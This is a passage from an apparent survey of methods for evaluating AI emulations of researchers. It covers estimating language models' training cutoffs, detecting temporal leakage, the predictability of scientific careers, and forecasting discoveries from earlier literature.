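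This warning matters to users who want current information, but a tester needs to know the latest version in a model's training data. The method finds the version that best matches what the model learned, which can be much older. A tester who took mid-2019 as RedPajama's cutoff would let in more than three years of later knowledge.

News articles may be a better guide than Wikipedia pages for research papers, since most of them are published once and then stay the same. Cheng and colleagues also measured perplexity on *New York Times* articles, and found that it rose in early 2020, when the Pile's web crawls end. A tester could measure perplexity on abstracts from the researcher's field in the same way. One person's papers would probably be too few, since the Wikipedia estimates became less consistent with only 50 pages. The method also requires a model's token probabilities, which many commercial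 providers don't release.

### Asking about dated events

In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) test a model using only its answers to questions. They had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from news reports published between 2021 and 2025, then kept 1,713, about seven a week, whose answers were hard to predict before the event. A language model scores each of the tested model's answers from 0 to 2, and an algorithm searches for dates at which the average score drops.

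For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the average dropped from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023. OpenAI declares a cutoff of July 2024, but the model outputs September 2021 when prompted for its cutoff. A tester who relied on that answer would treat almost three years of possible training data as unseen. The detected date of September 2023 could also be too early. If OpenAI's date is right, the training data may include some text from the ten months after the drop, but too little to keep the average up.

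Some models' averages drop more than once. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the early drop may mark the end of its initial training data, to which a smaller amount of later text was added. Refusals complicate this interpretation, because the share of questions the model declined rose from 29% to 47% and then 95%, and developers can train a model to decline questions about events it has read about.

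A model's knowledge can also extend past its declared cutoff. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 200 multiple-choice questions about financial facts from each month. OpenAI gives GPT-5.6-Sol a cutoff of 16 February 2026, but the model's accuracy reached its lower level only for questions about June. That estimate is uncertain, since resampling the questions gave dates from March to June. For GPT-6-Astra, which has an official cutoff of 30 April, the estimate was also June, and resampling hardly changed it.

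A model's knowledge cutoff can depend on the subject. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy levelled off in March 2026 on market movements, but not until August on economics and policy. So *HindsightBench* (2026) estimates the cutoff with the same task it audits. For an emulated researcher, this means estimating the cutoff with questions about papers in their field.

Paleka and colleagues advise treating a model's release date as the only strict limit, provided that nobody updates the model or its system prompt afterwards. If that leaves too little to test on, they suggest leaving a buffer of a few months after the reported cutoff. They found that GPT-4o, with a reported cutoff of October 2023, normally responded that it had no information about a meeting that year between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of 15 November. This may have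 been a guess, since by October newspapers were already discussing a visit. For someone who writes four papers a year, a six-month buffer would remove two papers from the test.

They also recommend testing over several separate periods, because one event can determine whether many predictions are correct. If a researcher joins a company in 2022, an emulation that happens to guess the move may get the next three years mostly right.

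### Why a steady score does not prove a model clean

Many researchers check for leakage by comparing a model's scores before and after its cutoff. A drop suggests that the model had memorised earlier answers, but *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) shows that the absence of a drop does not rule out leakage.

One test used mathematics and physics papers posted between May 2023 and June 2025. A language model turned theorems from 1,098 of the papers into 1,643 problems that take several steps to solve. Eight models, including the one that wrote the problems, showed no drop on problems from papers posted after their training cutoffs, and scored 2.19 percentage points higher on them on average. But when Zhang and colleagues made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of 400 of the papers, all three models tested did worse after their cutoffs, by 0.7 to 2.3 points. On a different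 set of mathematics abstracts, the drops were 3.5 to 5.3 points.

The models might have shown no drop because they had never read the papers. To rule this out, the team took 40 papers from the public training data of a model called OLMo2. They then used influence functions to estimate how much each document in a sample of 10,000 training documents contributed to the model's answers. The source paper ranked as the most influential document for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions, but for only 17.5% of the rewritten problems.

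A leak may not matter if reading the paper doesn't help a model solve the problem. This could well be true of a long proof. It is much less likely to be true when an emulation has to predict a researcher's next topic, because even a vague memory of the paper's title would reveal most of the answer.

A drop in a model's score does not prove leakage either. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) scored five leading models on questions settled at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so none could have memorised an answer. Four still did significantly better on the older questions. Models have the most information about the period just before their cutoffs, and this information gradually goes out of date, so their forecasts get worse even without leakage.

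They prove that no number of questions can solve this problem. Let *m* be the average error that a tester observes on questions from before the cutoff, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let *m*₀ be the error the model would have made without leaked information, and *L* the reduction due to leakage:

*m* = *m*₀ − *L*

The tester sees only *m*. Any value of *m*₀ between *m* and 1 fits the same data, so *L* could be anything from 0 to 1 − *m*.

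Their work also shows why faint memories matter. If leaked information moves a forecast a fraction *w* of the way towards the truth, the squared error is multiplied by (1 − *w*)². Suppose an emulation without leaked knowledge gives a 20% chance that a researcher will take up a topic, and the researcher does, so the squared error is 0.64. A half-remembered abstract that moves the forecast to 60%, halfway to the truth, cuts the error by 75%, to 0.16.

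To measure leakage, a tester needs information besides the scores, such as the model's exact training cutoff. Ordinary knowledge should become less useful gradually as questions concern later events, while memorised outcomes stop at the cutoff, so a sudden drop in performance there points to leakage. Zhang and Stadie tested this by training two copies of a Qwen model on the same documents, but showing only one copy the outcomes of the forecasting questions. At the cutoff, performance worsened by 0.052 in that copy and by 0.012 in the other.

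Among commercial models, only GPT-5.5 showed a clear jump on forecasting questions, at its documented cutoff of December 2025. Where no jump appeared, the test could easily have missed leakage below about 0.05 to 0.11. The GPT-5.5 result is based on 399 questions, far more than one person's papers could supply, so a tester would have to run this audit on the researcher's whole field.

A tester can also compare the model with one that has not seen the later work and whose knowledge goes out of date in a similar way. A poor match can inflate the leakage estimate. Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage in a Qwen model when they compared it with a better-matched model, but their estimate rose to 0.055 when they used the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. Small point-in-time models such as DatedGPT would therefore make poor controls for a strong emulation.

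### Checking the researcher's own record

A tester still needs to know whether the model was trained on this researcher's later papers. Gao and colleagues use a probe that could be adapted to check this. They give a model only a company's name and a date, and ask whether the share price went up, went down, or is "unknown". The combined probability of "up" and "down" measures how strongly the model seems to remember the price move. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, when its shares soared after news of a government loan, Llama 3.3 gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%. The measure fell almost to zero for dates after the model's training cutoff.

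They then found that the model forecast better where it had memorized more. When the model predicted share prices from headlines, a one-standard-deviation increase in the memory measure made its signal about a third stronger.

The tester could give the base model only a researcher's name and a year, and ask it which of several topics the researcher published on that year. If the emulation succeeds mainly on papers whose topics the base model picks correctly, leakage is a likely explanation. It isn't certain, because the base model could also pick correctly from earlier work if the researcher has always worked on one topic.

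A stricter test is to ask the model for something nobody could have predicted. Sarkar and Vafa gave Llama 2 the biographies of candidates in US House elections and told it to use only information from before election day. Even in races decided by 0.5% to 2% of the vote, it picked the winner 70% to 80% of the time. An emulation would fail a similar test if it produced the exact name the researcher later invented for a method.

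The system in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) checks each claim a model makes and has the model rewrite answers that include information from after the cutoff date, but it can miss later knowledge that the model uses without mentioning it.

The table sets out what each audit can establish.

| Audit | What a positive result shows | What a clean result cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on dated versions (Cheng and colleagues) | Which version of a source the model knows best | Later versions that it read less often |
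| Questions about dated events (Pęzik and colleagues) | Roughly when general knowledge thins out | A few later documents, or later knowledge of other subjects |
| Scores before and after the cutoff (Zhang and colleagues) | Little, because ageing knowledge also causes a drop | Leaked material that the questions don't bring out |
| Sudden change at a known cutoff (Zhang and Stadie) | Leakage near that date | Effects too small for the number of questions |
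| Recall from a name and date (Gao and colleagues) | Forecasts that rely on memory, if they improve with recall | Knowledge that the probe fails to bring out |
| Unpredictable facts (Sarkar and Vafa) | Leakage, if the facts really were unpredictable | Leaks that don't involve those facts |

These audits all examine the model, so they cannot show whether the tester used hindsight to choose the researcher or the questions. Readers can check this only if the tester publishes the selection rule and the full list of candidates.

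## How predictable are the paths of individual scientists?

A score in a temporal holdout test means little unless the tester knows how predictable researchers are. A program that repeats a researcher's old topics will score well if most people stay with them, while even a perfect emulation will often be wrong if careers depend heavily on chance. Researchers in the "science of science", who study scientists through their publication records, have collected evidence on this without using language models. Most physicists in their data stayed close to their earlier subjects, though typically about one paper in five had no visible link to the author's previous work. The timing of a scientist's most-cited paper looks random.

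### How far physicists move

Jia, Wang and Szymanski (2017), in *Quantifying patterns of research interest evolution*, compared the beginnings and ends of physicists' publication records. They used papers from the journals of the American Physical Society (APS) between 1976 and 2009. Each paper carries codes from a standard classification of physics, which has 67 main topics, such as superconductivity and nuclear structure. For each of 14,715 scientists, they averaged the codes of the first eight papers into a list of 67 numbers, *g*ᵢ, giving the weight of each topic. They did the same for the last eight papers to get *g*_f, and defined the change in interest as

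*J* = 1 − (*g*ᵢ · *g*_f) / (‖*g*ᵢ‖ ‖*g*_f‖).

*J* is 0 if the two sets of papers cover the same topics in the same proportions, and 1 if they have no topic in common. Suppose a physicist's first eight papers are all about superconductivity. If half of the last eight are about superconductivity and half about magnetism, *J* is 0.29. If a quarter are about superconductivity and the rest about magnetism, *J* is 0.68.

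The share of scientists fell exponentially as *J* rose. Small changes were the most common, and complete changes of subject were very rare. Using six or ten papers at each end instead of eight gave similar results.

Jia and colleagues then altered the records to find out what produces this pattern. When they counted each combination of topics only once per person, moderate changes became the most common, so repeated work on a few favourite subjects keeps *J* low. When they replaced each combination with a random one from elsewhere in physics, most scientists appeared to change greatly, which means that real scientists usually move to neighbouring subjects. Shuffling the order of each person's papers made large changes rarer than in the real records, because scientists tend to return to subjects they studied recently and gradually leave older ones behind. The last few papers before a cutoff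 should therefore be more useful to an emulation than the first few.

These data probably make scientists look more predictable than they are. Because there are only 67 topics, a physicist could abandon one theory of superconductivity for its rival and still have a *J* of 0. A physicist who left for biology would probably stop publishing in APS journals, so the later work would not be counted.

Jia and colleagues reproduced the exponential pattern with a simple model, inspired by Isaac Newton's description of himself as a boy looking for shells on the seashore. A scientist walks along a line, and each step is equally likely to go left or right. Some points have a pile of shells, usually small but occasionally large. Each time the scientist reaches a pile, they pick up one shell, which represents a paper. Topics change gradually along the line. In the simulation, the same three topics cover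 35 points before one of them changes.

The walkers in this model have no preferences, but as a group they move about as far as real physicists do. A model can therefore predict how far a population of scientists will drift without being able to predict what any of them will do next. The coin flips may stand in for reasons that a fuller record would reveal, and an emulation is an attempt to learn those reasons.

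### How often a paper breaks with earlier work

Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, identified each scientist's topics from the papers' references instead of classification codes. They linked two of a scientist's papers if the papers shared at least one reference, then used an algorithm to find clusters of closely linked papers. The main sample was 3,420 scientists with at least 50 papers in APS journals. Scientists most often had about four topics, not counting clusters of one or two papers. For half of the scientists, the three largest topics contained over 70% of their papers.

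Scientists often alternated between their topics. The probability that two consecutive papers were on different topics rose until about the twentieth year of a career. More recent generations worked on about as many topics as earlier ones but switched between them more often. *Quantifying the diaspora of knowledge in the last century* describes a similar trend across all areas of knowledge. In 1910 few authors contributed outside their own area, but by 2010 there were strong flows of authors between almost all areas.

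The 2018 preprint by Zeng and colleagues gives details of a model with two probabilities. The model places all APS papers in a network, again linking papers that share references, and a simulated scientist normally moves from one paper to a neighbouring one. With probability *p*, the scientist first goes back to a randomly chosen earlier paper and continues from there. With probability *q*, the next paper is two links away instead of one. Setting *p* to 0.6 gave about 1.8 active topics a year, as in the real data. They estimated *q* for each real scientist as

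*q* = *u* / *n*,

where *n* is the number of papers the person published and *u* is the number that had no reference in common with any of that person's earlier papers. The most common values were around 0.2.

This is probably the best available estimate of how often scientists depart from their earlier work, but it is rough. A paper on a new subject counts as a continuation if it cites a single old reference, perhaps for a standard method, and a paper on an old subject counts as a departure if all its references are new.

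If papers are independent and each has a 20% chance of being a departure, the probability of at least one departure is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% over five papers and 89% over ten. A prediction that the researcher will continue as before would be right for most individual papers, but over a few years it would probably miss at least one departure.

### Whether someone will move, and where to

It is much easier to predict whether a researcher will change topic than to predict the new topic. The base rate gives a reasonable estimate of whether the next paper will be on a new topic, and the person's career stage may improve that estimate slightly. To name the topic, an emulation has to choose from everything the person has never worked on. Researchers tend to move to neighbouring subjects, which narrows the choice, but each researcher has many of these.

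An overall score can hide this difference. The probability of naming the next paper's topic correctly is

P(correct) = P(continue) × P(right old topic) + P(depart) × P(right new topic),

where the second probability in each product applies only to papers of that kind. Suppose that 80% of papers continue an old topic, and that an emulation picks the right one 60% of the time. Suppose also that it names the new topic in 5% of departures. Its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 49%, and 48 of those 49 points come from continuations. An emulation that was twice as good at predicting new topics would score only 50%. A tester should therefore report accuracy on continuations and departures separately, much as *MUSES* counts only works that the researcher has never cited before.

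Coauthors may offer some clues about what a researcher will work on next. Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues (2024), in *Collaboration and topic switches in science*, found that scholars were more likely to start on a new topic the more they had collaborated before. They describe two intertwined mechanisms, social influence, where a scientist picks up a topic from a colleague, and selection, where a scientist chooses a colleague because of an existing interest in the topic. If selection is at work, the scientist's earlier papers might already show signs of that interest.

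### Which paper will matter most

Testers may care more about whether an emulation could have predicted a researcher's most important work than about routine papers. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) looked for signs that such work was coming in the records of 2,887 physicists with careers of at least 20 years. They measured a paper's impact by its citations in its first ten years.

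They found that a physicist's papers did not become more cited in the lead-up to the most-cited one, nor were they more cited afterwards. The most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any other in the sequence, which they call the random-impact rule. Most physicists published it in the first 20 years of their careers, but changes in how many papers they wrote each year fully explain this. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, while John Fenn published his prizewinning work late in life, after Yale had forced him to retire. *Success and luck in creative careers (2019)* found that the rule also holds in other creative careers.

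Under the rule, if a researcher writes 100 papers and a tester sets the cutoff after the seventieth without knowing what came later, the most-cited paper has a 30% chance of being among the 30 left to predict.

Sinatra and colleagues explain the differences between scientists with the formula

*c*₁₀ = *Q*ᵢ × *p*.

Here *c*₁₀ is a paper's citations after ten years, *Q*ᵢ is a constant for scientist *i*, and *p* is the project's potential, drawn at random from a distribution that is the same for everyone. The estimate of *Q*ᵢ is based on the average logarithm of a scientist's citation counts, so one very highly cited paper hardly affects it. Three physicists who had each written about 100 papers had *Q* values of 9.99, 3.31 and 1.49.

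*Q* is fairly stable. Sinatra and colleagues calculated it separately for the first and second halves of 823 careers, and for 95% of them the difference was no larger than chance would produce. They also used *Q*, estimated from a scientist's first 20 papers, to predict the person's h-index at the fortieth paper. The h-index is the largest number *h* such that *h* of the person's papers have at least *h* citations each. For 71% of scientists, the actual h-index was within two standard deviations of the prediction. The predictions are useful, but real careers seem to vary more than the model allows, since about 95% would have fallen within that range if the errors followed a normal distribution.

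The model also gives an idea of how much depends on the person. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log *c*₁₀ = log *Q*ᵢ + log *p*. Sinatra and colleagues estimate the variance of log *Q* at 0.21 and that of log *p* at 0.93, with no correlation between them. The project's share of the variation is therefore

0.93 / (0.93 + 0.21) ≈ 82%.

Knowing every scientist's *Q* exactly would explain less than a fifth of the variation in log citations between papers. The other factor, *p*, is called luck, but it includes everything that differs between one person's papers, such as how good the idea was. A forecaster who could read a paper would probably do better than one who knew only its author.

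It is also unclear what *Q* measures. Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that it could partly reflect a scientist's education, institution or field. They also studied only people who had lasted in academic research. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact (2021)* argues that *Q* may not be needed. It starts from an older model in which scientists cite a few papers at random and copy some of those papers' references, so that papers with many citations attract more. The original model doesn't fit Sinatra and colleagues' data, but the article shows that a modified version could explain why some scientists have many highly cited papers without assuming any difference in talent.

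*Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers (2017)* challenges the assumption that *Q* stays constant. This follow-up examines the timing of several of a person's best works instead of only the top one. As Zeng and colleagues summarise it, a career may include a period in which the scientist performs substantially better than usual. In the paper's model, a person's baseline can jump to a higher level, which amounts to a rise in *Q*. Hot streaks are compatible with the random-impact rule. If a streak can start at any point in a career, the best paper can come at any point too, but the second-best will tend to be close to it. An emulation trained on papers from before a streak would have to predict better work than any in its training data.

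All of this concerns citations, which an emulation could predict well without predicting what the papers will be about. Even the number of papers is hard to predict. According to CU Boulder's *The possibilities and limits of using data to predict scientific discoveries* (2017), Aaron Clauset and colleagues found that only a third of 2,453 computer scientists at North American universities fit the traditional view that scientists are most productive early on and then slowly decline.

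### What it costs to move

Scientists have good reasons to stay near their earlier work. The working version of *The pivot penalty in research* (*Nature*, 2025) measured how far new work departs from a scientist's previous research, and found that impact declined as that distance grew. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) praises the working version's data and broad applicability, but suggests that other factors might explain the result, such as the timing of rewards or changes in what journals prefer. It also questions the decision to base the analysis on journals instead of fields, and suggests saying more about the benefits of pivoting.

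Zeng and colleagues found a similar pattern among physicists. The 10% with the most citations per paper switched topics less than average at every career stage. The most productive 10% switched less than average in their first 12 years but more than average later. Neither result shows that switching does harm. Zeng and colleagues point out that a young scientist may keep changing topics because the work is uninteresting or too hard to yield results.

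People can face a penalty for changing field before their research careers begin. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots (2026)* examined applications to doctoral programmes, 15% of which succeeded. Applicants who wanted to change field by the average distance were 0.8 percentage points less likely to get in, a relative fall of 5.3%. A recommendation from someone in the new field seemed to remove about three-quarters of the penalty, though that estimate was not statistically significant on the study's main measure.

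A publication record reflects what other people rewarded as well as what the researcher wanted to do. If an emulation predicts a bold change of field that never happens, it may be right about what the researcher wanted and wrong about whether an admissions committee would allow it. A correct prediction that the researcher will continue similar work may reflect only that changing direction is hard for everyone. A matched-history control helps with this second problem because the matched researcher faces similar obstacles.

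### The ceiling that chance sets

In a 2017 essay in *Science*, Clauset, Daniel Larremore and Roberta Sinatra argued that some discoveries are much more predictable than others. A chart in the essay, which Clauset (2021) reproduced in his talk *Prediction and its limits for scientific discovery*, orders 17 major discoveries by how unexpected they were. The Higgs boson and gravitational waves are at the expected end, since theory and evidence had pointed to them for years. Penicillin and the cosmic microwave background are at the unexpected end. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson first encountered the microwave background as unexplained noise in a radio antenna, so no one could have predicted the discovery from even a complete record of their earlier work.

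Recognition can be just as unpredictable. Some papers, called "sleeping beauties", attract little attention for years and then suddenly become important. CU Boulder gives the example of a 1935 paper by Albert Einstein on quantum mechanics, which other physicists cited only modestly for several decades.

Even an emulation that reproduces a researcher's judgment exactly can mispredict her later work, because that work depends partly on events she doesn't control. Suppose that at the cutoff a biologist is waiting to hear about a grant that she has a 20% chance of getting. With the money she will start a project on a new topic, and without it she will continue her old one. Even if the emulation correctly predicts what she would do in either case, its best single prediction is that she will continue her old project, which has a 20% chance of being wrong.

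Giving probabilities doesn't remove the ceiling. If an event has a true probability *p* and the emulation correctly gives *p*, its expected Brier score is

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*),

which for the grant is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Nobody could do better on average without knowing the committee's decision, although a perfect score is 0.

The ceiling gets lower as the predictions reach further ahead. If a researcher's path depends on three independent events like this one, the most likely path has a probability of 0.8³ = 51%. With ten events, the probability falls to 11%. The ceiling also depends on how the tester scores the predictions. If an emulation gets two guesses, it can name both of the biologist's possible projects and always have one right. A prediction that she will still be studying cells in five years may be nearly certain to come true whatever happens to the grant.

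The best accuracy any model could reach for a real person is difficult to measure. In *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems*, a study of how posts spread on Twitter, Martin, Hofman and colleagues attribute prediction errors to inadequate data or models and to the inherent unpredictability of the system. Better methods can reduce only the first kind of error. Nobody can rerun a career to see how often it would turn out the same way, so the error of today's best methods is only an upper bound on the error due to chance.

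Some of those errors surely come from missing data. *PreScience*, for example, leaves out grants, conferences and institutions, though it acknowledges that they influence science. Clauset and colleagues suggest that data on preprints, workshop papers, conference presentations and rejected grant proposals would improve predictions. Rejected proposals would be especially useful for an emulation, because they show what a researcher wanted to do but couldn't.

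Natural experiments could set a lower bound on the role of chance by comparing similar people whose circumstances differ by accident. Applications just above and just below a funding cutoff are of nearly equal quality, so if the two groups of applicants later work on different topics, the money is the likely cause. Researchers can also compare scientists whose coauthor died suddenly with similar scientists who did not lose a coauthor.

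Suppose that half of a group of closely matched applicants get a grant, and that 60% of the winners and 30% of the losers take up a certain topic. A forecaster who doesn't know who won should give everyone a 45% chance, for an expected Brier score of 0.45 × 0.55 ≈ 0.248. A forecaster who does know should give winners 60% and losers 30%, for an expected score of 0.225. Winning the grant doubles the chance of taking up the topic, but not knowing who won worsens the best possible expected score by only about 0.02. Because a career contains many such accidents, one natural experiment measures only a small part of the ceiling on predictability.

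The career data contain hints of these effects but no clean measurement. Zeng and colleagues cite evidence that funding can increase scientists' interest in the areas it supports. Fenn published his prizewinning work after Yale forced him to retire, but nobody knows what he would have published if he had stayed.

A tester can raise the highest accuracy the emulation can achieve by giving it the outcomes of some of the chance events. If the emulation is given only the fact that the biologist got her grant, it should predict the new project every time, and a wrong prediction would reflect an error in its model of her.

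## How far can discoveries be forecast from earlier literature?

A forecast of a discovery doesn't have to name the person who will make it, so it avoids some of the chance events that make a single career hard to predict. Researchers have been trying to forecast discoveries from earlier papers since the 1980s, and their methods pick out future research much better than random guessing. But most of their tests count a forecast as correct once somebody studies the idea, even if the idea turns out to be wrong.

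### Joining two literatures

The information scientist Don Swanson began this line of work with a rule: if some papers link A to B, others link B to C, and none link A to C, then A may affect C.

Swanson's best-known example concerns Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold cuts off blood flow to the fingers and toes. He compared 25 articles on how fish oil changes the blood, for example by making it less viscous, with 34 articles on how similar changes might help Raynaud's patients. Citations did not connect the two groups. In 1986 he proposed that fish oil might relieve the syndrome, which nobody had suggested in print. The review *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* credits him with the phrase "undiscovered public knowledge" for conclusions like this one, whose parts are already published in separate fields.

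Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, cited a clinical trial of 32 patients as support. The full results, in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), were more mixed. Among patients taking fish oil, the median time before cold brought on an attack rose from 31 to 47 minutes after six weeks. But the trial found a benefit only in primary Raynaud's, the form not caused by another disease. The researchers could no longer trigger an attack in 5 of 11 of these patients on fish oil, compared with 1 of 9 on olive oil.

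One success is little evidence of how often the rule works, and the rule proposes far too many hypotheses. In *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, Wren (2004) used 12.9 million medical records to build a network with 10.9 million links between 112,805 genes, diseases, drugs and other objects, or about 193 links per object. If each of an object's 193 neighbours had 193 others, with no overlap, two steps would reach about 37,000 objects, a third of the network. Very common terms extend the reach further, since "blood" alone appears in 17.5% of the records.

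The hard part is therefore ranking the hypotheses. Wren scored each direct link by how much more often two terms appear together than chance would produce:

score = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)).

If A and B each appear in 10% of abstracts, they should appear together in 1% by chance, and a pair that does so scores 1. If they appear together in 5%, the score is 5. In the version that best matched the strength of known associations, a chain from A to C gets the score of its weaker link.

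Later researchers tested their ranking systems with an early form of temporal holdout, rerunning Swanson's cases on old records. *Supervised Learning Based Hypothesis Generation from Biomedical Literature* used only records from before 1986 for the fish oil case. *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* used records from before 1988 to look for Swanson's second well-known link, between magnesium and migraine. Its system ranked the right answer from first to fifth, depending on the settings. These reruns are weak evidence that a system would find the next discovery, because developers who already know the answer can keep adjusting the system until that answer ranks first.

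The magnesium case also shows that a forecast can help bring about what it predicts. In *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries* (2011), Swanson describes a 1973 article that reported stopping migraines with magnesium in ten patients. Other papers cited it only twice in the next 15 years. Swanson's 1988 paper discussed it along with two other neglected reports, and over the following decade 57 articles cited one or more of the three. All but two of them also cited Swanson. An emulation's predictions could influence a researcher in the same way, so a tester should keep them sealed.

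### Word embeddings

Swanson's rule needs somebody to decide what counts as a link. A word embedding avoids this by turning every word into a list of numbers, or vector, learned so that words with similar neighbours in the text get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors is cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Jia and colleagues subtracted it from 1 to measure how far a physicist's interests had moved.

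Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, used 3.3 million abstracts to learn an embedding of 200 numbers for each word. They then looked for materials whose embeddings were close to that of "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn heat into electricity. Some of the closest had never appeared in an abstract with that word. One compound, CsAgGa₂Se₄, ranked highly because it appeared with words such as "chalcogenide" and "band gap", which also appear in papers on thermoelectrics. This resembles Swanson's chain from A to C through B, but with thousands of words serving as B at once.

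To test the method, the team trained separate embeddings on the abstracts available before each year from 2001 to 2018. They used each set to list the 50 unstudied materials most likely to become thermoelectrics. Over the next five years, researchers were on average eight times more likely to study a listed material than a randomly chosen unstudied one. Many of the random materials were poor candidates, because most thermoelectrics need a band gap, a range of energies that electrons can't have. When the comparison included only random materials with a band gap, listed materials were three times more likely to be studied.

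One of the five top predictions from abstracts published before 2009 was CuGaTe₂, which researchers reported in 2012 and which is now one of the best thermoelectrics. Two others took eight or nine years to appear in the literature as promising. By 2019 nobody had studied the remaining two, which contain toxic or expensive elements. A sensible suggestion can therefore be a material that few laboratories would choose to study.

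### Links between concepts

Another approach is to represent a field as a network of concepts, where two concepts are linked if they have appeared together in a paper's title or abstract. Link prediction means estimating which unlinked pairs will become linked later.

Krenn and Zeilinger (2019), in *Predicting Research Trends with Semantic and Neural Networks*, built such a network for quantum physics, called SemNet, from 750,000 papers and 6,368 concepts. They described each unlinked pair of concepts by 17 numbers, including how many links each concept has, how many papers mention it, and how many short paths connect the two. A small neural network learned from past cases which values tend to precede a new link. For example, they trained it to predict the 2007 links from the 2002 network, then gave it the 2007 network and checked its predictions against the 2012 links.

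One example is a pair of concepts in quantum measurement, "interaction-free measurement" and "Leggett-Garg inequality". By the end of 2012, the first was linked to 135 concepts and the second to 141. No abstract mentioned both, but they were linked to about 31 of the same concepts. A 2014 paper connected them and received about 100 citations within four years.

Krenn and Zeilinger measured accuracy with the AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen pair that became linked above a randomly chosen pair that didn't. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. SemNet reached 0.85 for links formed by 2017, even though the test left out pairs that already shared 20% or more of their neighbours.

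The 2021 Science4Cast competition tested such forecasts in AI research. According to one entry, *A Method to Predict Semantic Relations on Artificial Intelligence Papers* (2022), competitors received the network up to 2017 and had to predict which concepts would be linked by 2020. Another entry, *Network-based link prediction of scientific concepts* (2022), explains that competitors could train on a 2014 network for which the 2017 links were known.

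In *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022) compared ten methods on a network of 64,719 concepts. The best reached an AUC of 0.93 for new links, and over 0.995 for pairs that would appear together in at least three papers. Models that used hand-chosen features beat those that learned their own features. Adding up the number of links the two concepts already had also worked better than some of the learned models. Much of the predictability therefore comes from popularity, since widely used concepts such as "neural network" eventually appear alongside almost every other concept.

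SemNet's most confident general forecasts for 2022 are similar. Six of the top ten pair "classical communication" with a broad term such as "hybrid system" or "many body physics". Krenn and Zeilinger also filtered the pairs by the concepts one physicist had used unusually often. They offered this personalized list as a source of ideas and did not check it against the physicist's later papers.

A high AUC is also compatible with a poor list of top predictions, because true links are rare. Only about 1–3% of the pairs in Science4Cast became linked. Suppose there are 10,000 pairs, of which 100 will be linked. A model sorts them into a "likely" group and an "unlikely" group, and ranks them at random within each. The likely group contains 90 of the 100 true links and 990 of the 9,900 other pairs. The chance that a true link ranks above a false one is then

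0.9 × 0.9 + ½ × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.90.

The first term covers cases where the model puts the true link in the likely group and the false one in the unlikely group. The second covers cases where both are in the same group, so their order is random. The AUC is high, at 0.90, but only 90 of the 1,080 likely pairs (8.3%) are true links, so about four of the model's top 50 predictions would be correct.

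Another model with the same AUC could rank many more correct pairs in its top 50. If the scores of true and false pairs followed bell curves of equal width, about 18 of the 50 would be correct. The AUC averages over the whole ranking, but someone using an emulation will look only at its first few guesses.

### Which scientists could reach the idea

None of these methods accounts for who is available to make a discovery. Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, included information about who wrote the earlier papers. They reasoned that a scientist who studies some property is more likely to ask whether lead titanate has it if the scientist or a coauthor has worked with lead titanate before.

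Sourati and Evans simulated these routes with random walks. A walk starts at a property, such as ferroelectricity, and moves to a random paper that mentions it. From there it moves to a random author or material in that paper, then to another paper involving that author or material, and so on. They then deleted the authors from each walk, treated what remained as a sentence, and learned embeddings from these sentences as Tshitoyan and colleagues had. Two materials can end up with similar embeddings because the same people have worked on both, even if no paper mentions both.

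With a cutoff at the start of 2001, the random-walk method roughly doubled the share of correct predictions for three energy-related properties, compared with embeddings of the text alone. In predicting which existing drugs might treat each of 100 diseases, the improvement was 43%. The largest gain was for COVID-19. From papers published before 2020, the method listed 50 drugs, of which 19 entered COVID-19 trials within a year, compared with five for the text-only method. One of the 19 was progesterone, which the earlier literature had rarely connected with coronaviruses. The walks reached it through papers on immunology and sex differences in disease, much as the trials' organisers did.

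Only part of the gain comes from knowing about people. When Sourati and Evans made the walks avoid authors almost entirely, the method still clearly beat the text-only embeddings, perhaps because it ignored vague words in the abstracts. Authors mattered most when the literature on a property was sparse, because with plenty of papers the walks could find the same connections without going through authors.

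The method can also predict who will make a discovery. For each year, Sourati and Evans listed the 50 authors whom short walks from a property were most likely to reach. On average, 40% of those listed for thermoelectric and ferroelectric materials published a discovery about the property in the following year, as did 20% of those listed for photovoltaics. This is closer to forecasting an individual than anything else in this literature, but a list of the busiest authors in each field might also do well. The method also predicts only that a person will find something, not the reasoning that would lead there.

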